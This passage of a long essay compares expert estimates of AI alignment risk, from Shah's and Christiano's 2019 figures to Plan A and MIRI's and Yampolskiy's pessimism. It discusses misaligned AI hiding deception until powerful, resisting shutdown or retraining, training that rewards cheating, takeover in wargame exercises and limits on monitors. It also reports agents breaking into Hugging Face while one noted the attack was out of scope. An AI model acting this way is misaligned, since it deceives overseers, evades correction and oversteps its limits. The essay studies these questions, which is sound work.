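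Davis's number was that low partly because he would have been surprised by human-level AI within 50 years. He said some things would impress him, including a program that could answer questions about a simple story or a film. AI systems can now do both. Davis had said that startling progress in understanding would shorten his timeline and make the safety problem harder, so his 2019 estimate is a poor guide to what he should think today.

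Hanson's objection was mainly about timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he compared early safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. They would have known too little to help, and the resources would have been more useful later. According to Shah's newsletter, he wanted a few people, perhaps a hundred, to pay attention in the meantime. In *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, Bergal (2019) suspected that much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI came from his view that human-level AI was at least a century away. His argument for waiting is much weaker now, because he wanted researchers to have concrete systems to study, and they have had them for years.

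Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 percent worse in expectation. That could mean a 10 percent chance of losing all of the future's value or a 20 percent chance of losing half of it. The estimate excludes every other danger from AI, including misuse.

### How Shah's 90 percent changed in the retelling

Shah's estimate became the best known of the five, and people worded it differently each time they repeated it. Bergal had asked how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90 percent, then settled on 90, though he felt this was too confident.

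| Version | Outcome | What is missing from the world |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question | Things "go well" | Additional safety research "by us" |
| Shah's explanation | "We're still fine" | The AI safety field, though its past work and conscientious AI researchers remain |
| AI Impacts' summary | AI doesn't cause human extinction by working against people | Additional intervention by "current longtermists" |
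| Bergal's forum post | AI systems are "safe" | "Additional intervention" |
| Shah's newsletter | AI doesn't cause an existential catastrophe | Additional intervention by longtermists |

(Longtermists are people who give great weight to humanity's long-run future.)

These outcomes differ a lot, because AI could be unsafe, or ruin the future, without killing everyone. A commenter on Bergal's post pointed out that if 90 percent were right for all the versions, there would be almost no chance of any bad outcome short of extinction. Shah replied that he had been talking only about AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, and that AI Impacts' summary was the best version. He also warned against taking the number too seriously, saying that on another day he might have said 80 or 95 percent, though probably not 70 or 99.

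Shah's scenario removes only the future work of one community. AI researchers still notice failures and fix them, and they can use everything the safety field had learned by 2019. Someone who read only the forum post could miss this and think he expected AI to be safe if nobody did anything about safety. Gleave's question also left all ordinary AI research in place. None of these estimates is therefore the chance of success with no safety work at all, which may not be a meaningful quantity if Davis is right.

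The world without that community has also become harder to imagine. Christiano was already working at OpenAI in 2019, and Shah now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A company's normal safety work now includes work by people whom the 2019 interviewees were asked to leave out.

### How much a dedicated community would add

The optimists who worked on safety thought that safety work made a big difference. In the discussion of Bergal's post, Shah supposed that longtermists could halve the risk, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20. Much more effort than he expected from them might reduce it to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30. He thought the extra gain would be small because more work by longtermists wouldn't lead everyone else to do more, and because each piece of research would help less than the last. He thought the risk might fall to 1 in 1,000 if the work was very successful, rather than if there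 was just more of it.

Shah then raised his estimates of the risk because he was pessimistic about worlds where AI improves suddenly. He thought these worlds should add about 5 points to his estimate without longtermists and 4 points to his overall estimate. That makes the risk about 15 percent without longtermists and 9 percent with the effort he expected, so their work raises the chance of success by 6 points, from 85 to 91 percent. Respondents to the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers expected a slightly larger gain, 9 points on average, from the future work of much the same community.

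Gleave expected a larger change. He thought that if the safety community kept growing at its current pace, the chance that AI would pose a significant risk of harm would fall from 60–70 percent to 30–40 percent, or to 10–20 percent in the best case. His reasoning roughly shows how the chance of success depends on effort. He saw a 20 to 30 percent chance that developers would solve the problem by default unless they were completely careless, and about a 10 percent chance that the problem was so hard that nothing would help. In the remaining cases, effort might decide the outcome.

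Christiano thought that a thousand people working full-time for 20 years might cut the expected loss of the future's value from 10 percent to 5 percent. That is 20,000 researcher-years, a hundredth of the effort in Bensinger's survey. He estimated that one additional person would contribute about a thousandth of that improvement, or 1 part in 20,000 of the future's value, and called this a good deal.

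All three thought that dedicated work could roughly halve the danger. Their agreement isn't strong evidence, since Shah supposed the halving and Christiano called his figures made up. But it shows that someone can expect ordinary effort to be enough and still think extra effort is very valuable, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be an enormous risk by the standards of any other technology.

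### Statements since 2019

Christiano's later estimate was no more optimistic. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failed alignment makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. Hanson remained confident, putting the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at less than 1 percent, according to Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Gleave's estimate of 60 to 70 percent assumed no specialised effort of the kind made by FAR.AI, which he co-founded and runs. The Future of Life Institute describes FAR.AI as combining technical research with policy advocacy and field-building.

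In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI doomers and doubters*, Shah said that nobody had a very compelling argument that AI would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. He also disagreed with most machine-learning researchers, who think that training a model on a sensible reward is enough. In June 2026 he told Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, that there was still no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. Wiblin contrasted this with the view of most people in AI safety, who think that avoiding such goals will take a massive effort.

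Shah's account of his work at Google DeepMind suggests that developers can find it hard to fix what goes wrong, even when they have every reason to. A company has to produce a single model that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and a change that makes the model safer will affect how well it meets some of the other constraints in ways nobody anticipated.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, now argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. But a problem can be solvable without ordinary effort being enough to solve it, and Leike has spent years on teams set up specifically to work on alignment. His assessment fits the "tractable" position, that success takes a feasible amount of special effort, at least as well as it fits the view that no special effort is needed.

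### Failures that stay hidden

The argument for ordinary effort depends on people seeing failures while they are still small. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend might behave well until it was powerful enough to pursue them openly. Until then, the developers would see nothing to fix, so their commercial incentive to fix problems wouldn't help. Bergal raised a version of this objection with Shah in 2019.

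Shah agreed that if misaligned AI caused extinction, deception would almost certainly be involved. But he doubted that the first serious deception would be the one that led to extinction. He expected earlier and weaker systems to try to deceive people and get caught, which would prompt an investigation. He admitted he had no particular argument that things couldn't happen otherwise.

A colleague put a harder case to Shah in a chat, and later posted the exchange in the comments under Bergal's post. The colleague argued that people might catch a system deceiving them and wrongly believe they had fixed it. The next system would be smarter and harder to catch, and only one person in charge of a big team would need to make this mistake. Shah replied that a few failed fixes would teach people to expect more of them, and that shareholders, governments, laws and public opinion constrain anyone with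 the resources to build such a system. He didn't claim this ruled the scenario out, and thought he and his colleague might not be far apart on how likely it was.

Christiano thought that clear evidence of danger would help, because people don't want to build AI that will turn on them. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Bergal (2019) reports that he thought people who aren't worried now may become worried as human-level AI gets closer. He also said that catching an AI being nice only so that it could betray people later, despite modest efforts to prevent this, would change his mind about how real the problem was. It would make him more worried about the technology, but also more hopeful about how people would respond.

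According to Bergal, researchers at MIRI reject both assumptions behind these replies. They tend to expect human-level AI to arrive quickly and perhaps suddenly, and they expect developers to fix problems only superficially and release the system again. Noticing a flaw also helps only if there is time to fix it, and some researchers think a few months would not be enough.

Shah's low estimate of the risk depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. He put the chance of doom at 70 percent or more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he had little confidence in that figure. If his original 10 percent applies only to gradual progress, the 5 points he added for sudden progress imply that he gave it about a one in twelve chance. Someone who agreed with him about everything else but gave sudden progress a 50 percent chance would put the risk at 40 percent.

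## The view that success depends on how much time and effort is spent

Some people think the odds of success depend mainly on how long developers have to fix what goes wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that AI systems will probably turn on people if companies keep racing towards superintelligence, but that researchers could probably align them if they had about a decade and used it well. His team at the AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the team thinks governments should do instead.

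In the new scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to ban the runaway progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research. Each country regulates its own companies, which must publish how they train their most advanced models. After a halt of about six months to set this up, AI improves at roughly the pace of the past two decades. It reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s instead of 2030. Governments then halt progress again until researchers solve alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. If alignment took longer, the second halt could continue indefinitely.

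Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized Plan A as slowing everything down. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thought so short a summary was easy to misunderstand. The plan is slow only compared with an AI race. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and a few years later only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. This matters for judging the odds that alignment succeeds, because AI workers do most of the plan's alignment research.

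### The authors' odds

Kokotajlo gave three estimates, each for a different outcome or under a different condition, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in late July 2026.

| Estimate | Outcome | Condition | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15% | "Total catastrophe" | Governments carry out Plan A | The team's, as Kokotajlo remembered it |
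| More likely than not | AIs "turn on us" | "Current conditions" | Kokotajlo's own |
| 5–20% | Governments carry out Plan A "or something like it" | None | The range of the authors' guesses |

Kokotajlo didn't define "total catastrophe", but he gave the figure while discussing dictatorship and social upheaval, so it probably covers more than misaligned AI. He added that people's answers differed. Greenblatt, whom the AI Futures Project lists among the plan's six authors, had earlier put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under strong international cooperation. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since AI takeover is only one kind of catastrophe.

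By "current conditions" he presumably meant the race between companies and between countries. Earlier in the interview he had said that people wouldn't be controlling the AIs if the race continued at maximum speed.

The third estimate is low because Kokotajlo thinks several parts of the plan are unlikely, including any major deal with China and any rule that makes companies go much slower than they could. The deal might also come too late, because his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that the runaway progress would begin before the scenario's deal does. He now wishes the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it.

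When the interviewer asked whether researchers would solve alignment with enough time, Kokotajlo said they probably would if governments do Plan A really well. But overall, he thinks they won't solve it in time. These views are consistent if Plan A is unlikely. As a rough illustration, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent under Plan A and 50 percent otherwise. If Plan A has a 5 percent chance of happening, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.50, or about 48 percent. If Plan A has a 20 percent chance, the overall risk is still 43 percent. Like Lena in the earlier example, someone with these views is pessimistic largely because of what they expect governments to do.

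### Why a few months might not be enough

Kokotajlo starts from the problem Shah's critics raised, that a misaligned AI might hide its flaws until it no longer needs to. Developers can't find such flaws just by testing for the bad outcome, because that outcome would be a catastrophe. So they lack the quick, reliable feedback that lets engineers correct most other technologies.

The next step in the argument is that delays accumulate. Between today's systems and superintelligence there may be several new kinds of AI, each with several training runs and many smaller changes. At some of these points researchers will find a problem, stop to work out its cause, and perhaps start again with a different design. Five such delays of four months each would total 20 months. Greenblatt expected a leading company to be only two to nine months ahead of its rivals.

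Kokotajlo also argues that making AI safe must slow development at least a little, just as seat belts must add something to the price of a car. Companies probably train their models partly on coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so the training rewards cheating. Fixing the tasks takes time, and it isn't the top priority for companies in a race. Safer designs may also be less efficient. An AI that reasons in a form people can't read might be, say, five times as efficient as one that reasons in English, so a developer who chose English would fall behind. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. If so, a developer who won't accept any delay has almost no chance of success.

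These arguments support the claim that alignment takes some extra time, but they don't establish how much. A developer might need only a few weeks if problems are rare and easy to fix. Kokotajlo expects it to take more than a year, mainly because creating a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values is a deep, unsolved problem, and most things take longer than three months. His expectation that AI will do much of this research weakens that comparison, because people solved past problems at human speed.

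Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. His description of the plan suggests why. He is optimistic that a couple of years of well-funded, fairly ordinary science could produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative in every situation researchers have managed to test. But nobody could be sure that these AIs would stay honest in new situations, or that the successors they built would be honest too. That assurance might require new mathematics and entirely new kinds of AI system, and he wants an enormous AI workforce to develop them.

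He imagines a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, and thinks they could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year, 50,000 times the total that Bensinger asked his respondents to assume. Not all of this labour would be equally useful, because people would need time to understand and check the results, and some experiments take a fixed amount of time.

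The plan therefore depends heavily on getting the first generation of AIs that do research right. Kokotajlo says that people at MIRI expect things to go wrong before then, because decision-makers will approve AIs that only seem aligned. Zvi quotes MIRI's Nate Soares as saying that humans who work with AIs on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. Kokotajlo agrees that this is the most likely way for the plan to fail. He thinks regulators are most likely to approve a dangerous system early in the deal, before they and the scientists have had time to learn. Someone who expects researchers to get past this stage should think extra years help a great deal, and much more than someone who doesn't, because the AIs can then do most of the work.

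### The odds at other lead times

In an online debate about whether to slow AI down or shut it down, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that what matters is how the likelihood of alignment success changes with the years of lead time spent during takeoff, the period when AI rapidly becomes far more capable. The team was trying to survey the thinkers it most respected on this question, to collect their estimates of that curve. The writer was almost certainly Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the plan, because a later comment calls two people who had replied "Ryan" and "Thomas", and Ryan Greenblatt had replied separately.

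No results seem to have appeared. Larsen himself expected that going from no lead time to years or decades would substantially raise the chance of success. He thought that only someone who believed current alignment plans were almost certainly doomed should give up on Plan A. The survey would be valuable because surveys of safety researchers have so far specified at most two effort levels. But people the team respects are likely to share many of its assumptions, so their curves might be steeper than those of the wider field.

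Public estimates for shorter lead times are scarce. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice from Greenblatt and Larsen to a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and willing to slow down for several months. It describes misaligned AI takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome" even for a company that follows the advice. That could mean a probability below 50 percent if there are several other outcomes. Greenblatt and Larsen call the notes containing their advice a very rough draft, and they expect companies to behave much less reasonably in practice.

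The roadmap's judgment and Greenblatt's risk estimates (75 percent with almost no effort, 7 percent with about ten years) together suggest that a lead of a few months leaves much of the danger in place. They also suggest that most of the improvement comes somewhere between one year and ten, but don't show when. If the chance of success rises steeply in the second year, a modest US lead would be very valuable, but if it rises mainly after the fifth, an international agreement would be almost essential.

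The value of a month of lead time also depends on when it is used. The roadmap's default is to pause once AIs are capable enough to automate AI research, because they can then speed up safety research too, but the company risks losing control of its systems before it reaches that stage. Some options also need a minimum amount of time. The roadmap's very low-confidence guess is that a massive effort with the help of powerful AIs could produce whole-brain emulations in three to five years. Emulated people could then work at AI speeds, without anyone having to trust an AI's judgment. This option is almost hopeless for a company with a few months' lead, so the chance of success may rise in steps as lead time increases.

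The AI Futures Project has also explored these questions in about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most exercises start a few months before AI research becomes automated. By the end, the AIs could usually take over easily if they were misaligned. In about ten exercises, the US and Chinese players started with an informal agreement to do something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the outcomes were much better on average.

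The exercises can't show that more time makes alignment succeed, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. They are more useful for showing how governments might waste that time. In about two of the Plan A exercises, governments restricted computing power without making AI research open. Few people could work with advanced AI, so alignment research made little progress over several years. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. In another exercise, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

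In a comment that Zvi quotes, Greenblatt says that Plan A is fairly robust to being done partially or badly, as long as it keeps the verification and very strong openness. The failed exercises are consistent with this, since they left out the openness.

### Whether a long slowdown would last

Zvi thinks the strongest and loudest objection to a treaty is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. If that's right, the world will get the extra time anyway, and a treaty would add little. Other critics accept that the danger is close but doubt that a slowdown would last long enough to help.

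Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, gives several reasons for limiting the slowdown to a decade or two in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, where he says the opinions are his own. First, agreements collapse. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. START is a fairly encouraging precedent for a plan that needs about ten years, but a discouraging one for a plan that needs fifty. Second, countries could cheat. The team estimates that a country could hide about 1.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so a small laboratory might eventually be able to train a dangerous system.

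Alexander also points out that delay prolongs other dangers that advanced AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As alignment research continues, the risk from AI falls while these risks build up, and at some point further delay does more harm than good. Beyond that point, more lead time could still raise the chance that alignment succeeds while lowering the chance that humanity does well. A survey that asked only about alignment would not measure the second effect.

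Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a failed slowdown could leave the world in more danger than no slowdown. Plan A mostly holds back new algorithms while letting computing power grow, which Davidson reads as about a hundredfold growth between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). More countries and companies would also be able to start such a burst, and each would have a reason to go first if it suspected the others would.

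Davidson notes that this matters less to people who are already very pessimistic. The point can be made precise. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe from racing now, *s* the risk if a slowdown holds, *c* the risk if it collapses, and *b* the chance that it collapses. The slowdown lowers the total risk if

(1 − b) × s + b × c < r, which means b < (r − s) / (c − s)

Suppose a pessimist puts *r* at 75 percent, *s* at 10 percent and *c* at 90 percent. The slowdown is then worth attempting unless the chance of collapse is above 81 percent. An optimist who puts *r* at 10 percent, *s* at 5 percent and *c* at 50 percent should oppose it if the chance of collapse is above 11 percent. They would therefore disagree about whether to sign the deal even if they agreed that governments had, say, a 50 percent chance of keeping it.

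The team proposes making *c* no larger than *r*. Under the plan, if the deal breaks down, countries destroy the computing power they have built since it began, which returns them to roughly where they started. The slowdown would then reduce the risk no matter how likely the deal was to collapse. Kokotajlo thinks the world might even be somewhat better off after a collapse than before the deal, because researchers would have learned more about alignment in the meantime and more people would be prepared.

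Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. They would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A country that caught its rival cheating could prefer to join the race, and even a few days of hesitation might be too long. He would start by banning new chips and factories and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could switch to the AI Futures Project's approach later, whereas switching in the other direction would mean destroying things of enormous value. The drawbacks are that new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and progress from computing power is probably safer than progress from new algorithms. Davidson isn't sure which approach is better, and is still sympathetic to Plan A overall.

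Davidson also worries that the plan would help China catch up, which could lead to a global dictatorship if the deal failed. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

Larsen preferred Plan A to a much longer halt mainly because agreements of this kind often broke down in the team's exercises. Kokotajlo gives the same reason. He says he would favour something much closer to a complete shutdown if he became convinced that governments could keep a deal for decades, and a faster plan if even a ten-year deal required the US and China to trust each other blindly.

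## The view that no effort on the present path would be enough

Some researchers think a decade of delay would be far too short, and others think no amount of delay would help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at MIRI think people could align a superintelligence in principle, but that present methods will fail however much developers spend on them. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, probably for decades. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control, so research during a halt wouldn't help either.

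MIRI and Yampolskiy both put the chance of success near zero for any effort that AI companies are likely to make, so a survey could easily record their views as the same. But MIRI expects the odds to improve at much higher levels of effort, and Yampolskiy doesn't. MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares even want humanity to build superintelligence in the coming decades, though not yet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his review of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that this might surprise readers.

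### MIRI's argument

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) starts from the claim that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. The next premise is that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult projects require that, and would resist being switched off or retrained, because either would interfere with its goal.

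MIRI then argues that developers can't choose an AI's goal. Training adjusts behaviour that developers can measure, and many goals could produce the same good behaviour in tests. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who crave sugar and fat even when these harm them. Finally, MIRI argues that a superintelligence with almost any unintended goal would have a use for the resources people live on, and people couldn't stop it from taking them.

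The claim about goals is the most disputable. It relies heavily on the comparison with evolution, and Yudkowsky acknowledges in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, that this is a single example. MIRI accepts that modern training is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also look for bad results and change the training, which evolution could not do.

MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't make an aggressive policy response soon. MIRI gives no figure for the case where they do.

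In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky set a low standard for success, saying he would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that anyone who could make extinction less than roughly certain could probably get the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort. This implies that the chance of success stays near zero over a wide range of effort and then rises almost vertically, so modest improvements in safety research would barely change the odds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks achievable gains in research, regulation and corporate responsibility are orders of magnitude too weak.

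On this view, people don't know enough to succeed. Yudkowsky imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple methods that work. With it, he thought, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of a simple method was a component of neural networks that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. It works much better than the complicated component that most networks used before it, but researchers took decades to adopt it. They had that much time because failed neural networks didn't kill anyone.

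### What might be enough

MIRI doubts that money would buy the missing knowledge, and expects a well-funded crash programme to fail because the organisers couldn't tell which experts were right and the experts would have strong incentives to oversell their own proposals. *AGI Ruin* predicted that an extra billion dollars would produce mostly noise, and that paying $5 million each to geniuses from other fields wouldn't produce great alignment work. AI safety funders now expect to give more than a billion dollars a year, so the first prediction is more or less being tested, though people who disagree about what counts as progress will probably disagree about the result too.

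Yudkowsky (2023) wrote on Twitter that he no longer believed 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough for today's civilisation to solve alignment. He thought academic bureaucracy couldn't tell real alignment work from bogus work, so people would first have to increase human intelligence. Wei Dai, who also writes about AI risk, replied that if this were true, policymakers couldn't tell that Yudkowsky was right either. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Dai suggested talking more about other reasons to slow AI down.

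In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often believed they had found a way to turn lead into gold. They think people a step or two smarter than Einstein might learn to recognise when they didn't have a solution, and unlike AI systems would start with ordinary human motives. But these people would still need years or decades, and they couldn't win a race against AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares consider human enhancement the most promising of several options, though they are very unsure it would work. Elsewhere on the site, they accept that governments can't monitor AI development forever, so a halt has to lead to something else.

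*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIRI's governance team would arrange the halt. The US and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They would also restrict research on algorithms, because inspectors can't watch every computer and the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. Ten years at that rate would cut it by a factor of about 59,000 (3¹⁰).

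Scher and colleagues are less certain than Yudkowsky about what effort can achieve. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, and that AI systems might automate alignment research successfully if companies were far more cautious. They want to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the agreement. They suggest several conditions for ending the halt, including an established consensus that alignment methods work. That condition is reassuring only if experts can recognise such methods, which Yudkowsky doubted in 2023.

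### Fatal problems that extra time might not reveal

More time lets researchers fix the problems they can find, but MIRI worries that some fatal problems, such as the deception that Shah's critics feared, won't appear until an AI is capable enough to kill everyone.

*AGI Ruin* gives a rough estimate of how many alignment problems might stay hidden. If deliberate deception is typical of a superintelligence's alignment problems in how early it appears, about half of them would first appear after it does. Yudkowsky offered this as a guess made without any other information, and it's hard to see how anyone could make a much better one.

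A simple model shows how this affects the value of time. Let *v* be the chance that researchers fix every fatal problem that is visible in weaker systems, and let *h* be the chance that no hidden one remains unsolved. If these are independent,

P(success) = v × h

Suppose ten more years would raise *v* from 20 to 90 percent. If *h* is 5 percent, the chance of success rises from 1 percent to 4.5 percent. If *h* is 70 percent, it rises from 14 to 63 percent. So two people can agree about how much a delay would help ordinary research and still disagree about whether it would make success likely.

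The value of *h* depends on how many hidden problems there are and whether they are related. With ten unrelated problems, *h* is about 0.1 percent if each has a 50 percent chance of being solved, and about 35 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. If the problems share a cause, one discovery could solve several of them, and *h* would be higher.

People who expect effort to help can reply that *h* also rises with time. Researchers can deliberately produce the dangerous problems in weaker systems, where people would survive a failure. Yudkowsky agreed that this would help if they predicted the right problems, managed to reproduce them, and found solutions that still worked in more capable systems, but thought all that sounded hard. Researchers can also develop theory, or tools for examining an AI's internal workings, that would reveal problems its behaviour doesn't. MIRI wants a long halt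 partly because it thinks such work could take generations. The dispute is therefore about how fast *h* rises. To be more than 90 percent confident of extinction, one has to be fairly sure that hidden problems do exist, not just that they could, and that people won't anticipate them in time.

A commenter on *AGI Ruin* replied that many alignment researchers, like Shah, expect visible failures in weaker systems first. This has partly happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann (2026) recounts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that one agent noted the attack was outside the intended scope but favoured continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Developers can learn from a visible failure like that, but it gives little indication of how many hidden ones there are.

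Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes hidden problems seriously but is much less pessimistic. According to the summary of a 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he thinks AI companies' plans might work, but he says nobody has compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He wants to slow AI development and fund a much broader range of theoretical and experimental research.

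### Why Yudkowsky objects to "P(doom)"

Other people have estimated the probabilities that Yudkowsky and his colleagues would give. Scott Alexander's review puts MIRI's probability that AI wipes out humanity at 95 to 99 percent, though it calls MIRI's staff "kind of cagey" about it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* puts Yudkowsky's figure at roughly 95 to 100 percent. Neither estimate includes the condition that MIRI attached to its 90 percent.

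Yudkowsky wishes people would stop trading P(doom) figures, for reasons reproduced in the forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He argues that a useful probability would be conditional on some action, which P(doom) usually isn't, and that people with the same number may have very different ideas of how AI works. Forcing a rough intuition into a number may also distort it, and most people lack the calibration training to give a meaningful one. He also thinks people treat their number like a star sign, which makes it harder to think clearly about the questions behind it. He would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

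Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has also declined to give a number. He wasn't particularly confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

The complaints about missing conditions and differing models are sound, but they are better reasons for asking several conditional questions than for giving no numbers. One commenter on the post constantly used estimates of the risk under particular plans and facts about misalignment to decide which situations to work on. Others found Yudkowsky's replacement question unclear about whose policy it means and whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10 percent or 1 percent. One compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

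Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so the objection about calibration is harder to answer. But it applies equally to near-certainty expressed in words. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies a probability close to 100 percent, and leaving out the number only makes that claim harder to compare with the authors' other beliefs.

### The claim that lasting control is impossible

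In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answers that controlling superintelligence is like building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

Yampolskiy set out his premises in Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*. He argued that companies seem to be creating AGI, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Control would have to last forever, and he put the chance of achieving that at "close to zero". He also spoke of having to add another nine to his risk estimate, as in going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The estimate assumes that someone builds superintelligence, and in his view no amount of safety research would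 change it much. He still held this view in an April interview (transcript in Singju Post, 2026), where he urged developers to build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, instead.

Yampolskiy told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he began his research believing control was possible, but then found that every component of a potential solution was either known to be impossible or very likely to be impossible in practice. The second claim is much weaker than the first. MIRI would also expect nobody to have found a method yet if the problem were solvable but very hard.

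The word "perpetual" makes the argument sound stronger than it is. If the chance of losing control is 1 percent every year, control has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is below 2 percent. An aligned superintelligence might reduce the risk in this way by helping to improve its own safeguards. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore incomplete without a separate reason to think the risk can't keep falling.

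### What the formal results prove

Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable, and surveys theorems that limit what anyone can guarantee. No procedure can always determine whether an AI that can run any program satisfies a given alignment property on every input. No finite number of tests can certify such a property in general if the range of possible inputs is unlimited. Similarly, no monitor can always tell whether an action by a sufficiently expressive system will cause harm.

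But Großmann still considers alignment an important form of risk control, and he notes that these worst-case results don't show that every restricted system is hard to check. He objects to treating alignment as something people can finish once and for all, and he criticises MIRI for wanting to stop AI development until somebody has "solved" it. He also argues that human values conflict, change, and may change further under AI's influence. That is less of a problem if the goal is only for AI to do what developers or users intend, although he thinks intentions are often ambiguous too.

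Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication alignment might take. A person and an AI count as aligned on a task if their estimates of an agreed objective differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. For one person, one AI and one task, the number of messages they need grows no faster than

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where *D* is the number of possible situations in the task. *D* can be enormous. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion situations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Nayebi also proves that no method can avoid an impractical cost when the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially.

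These results hold even if the person and the AI start with different expectations about the world. If they start with the same expectations, an earlier theorem that Nayebi cites gives a limit that doesn't depend on *D*. An AI trained on human writing presumably starts closer to people's expectations than an arbitrary system would, but the theorem requires an exact match, which Nayebi considers unrealistic. Nayebi looks for other conditions that make alignment more feasible, such as ways to avoid considering every situation.

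### Guarantees and good odds

A proof that nobody can guarantee success in every case is little evidence of how often people will succeed. For example, no procedure can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. They can do this because they choose how to write the program. AI developers might likewise choose designs that are easier to check, or accept a small risk without a proof. Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for provable alignment, so an AI could meet his standard even if all of these theorems hold.

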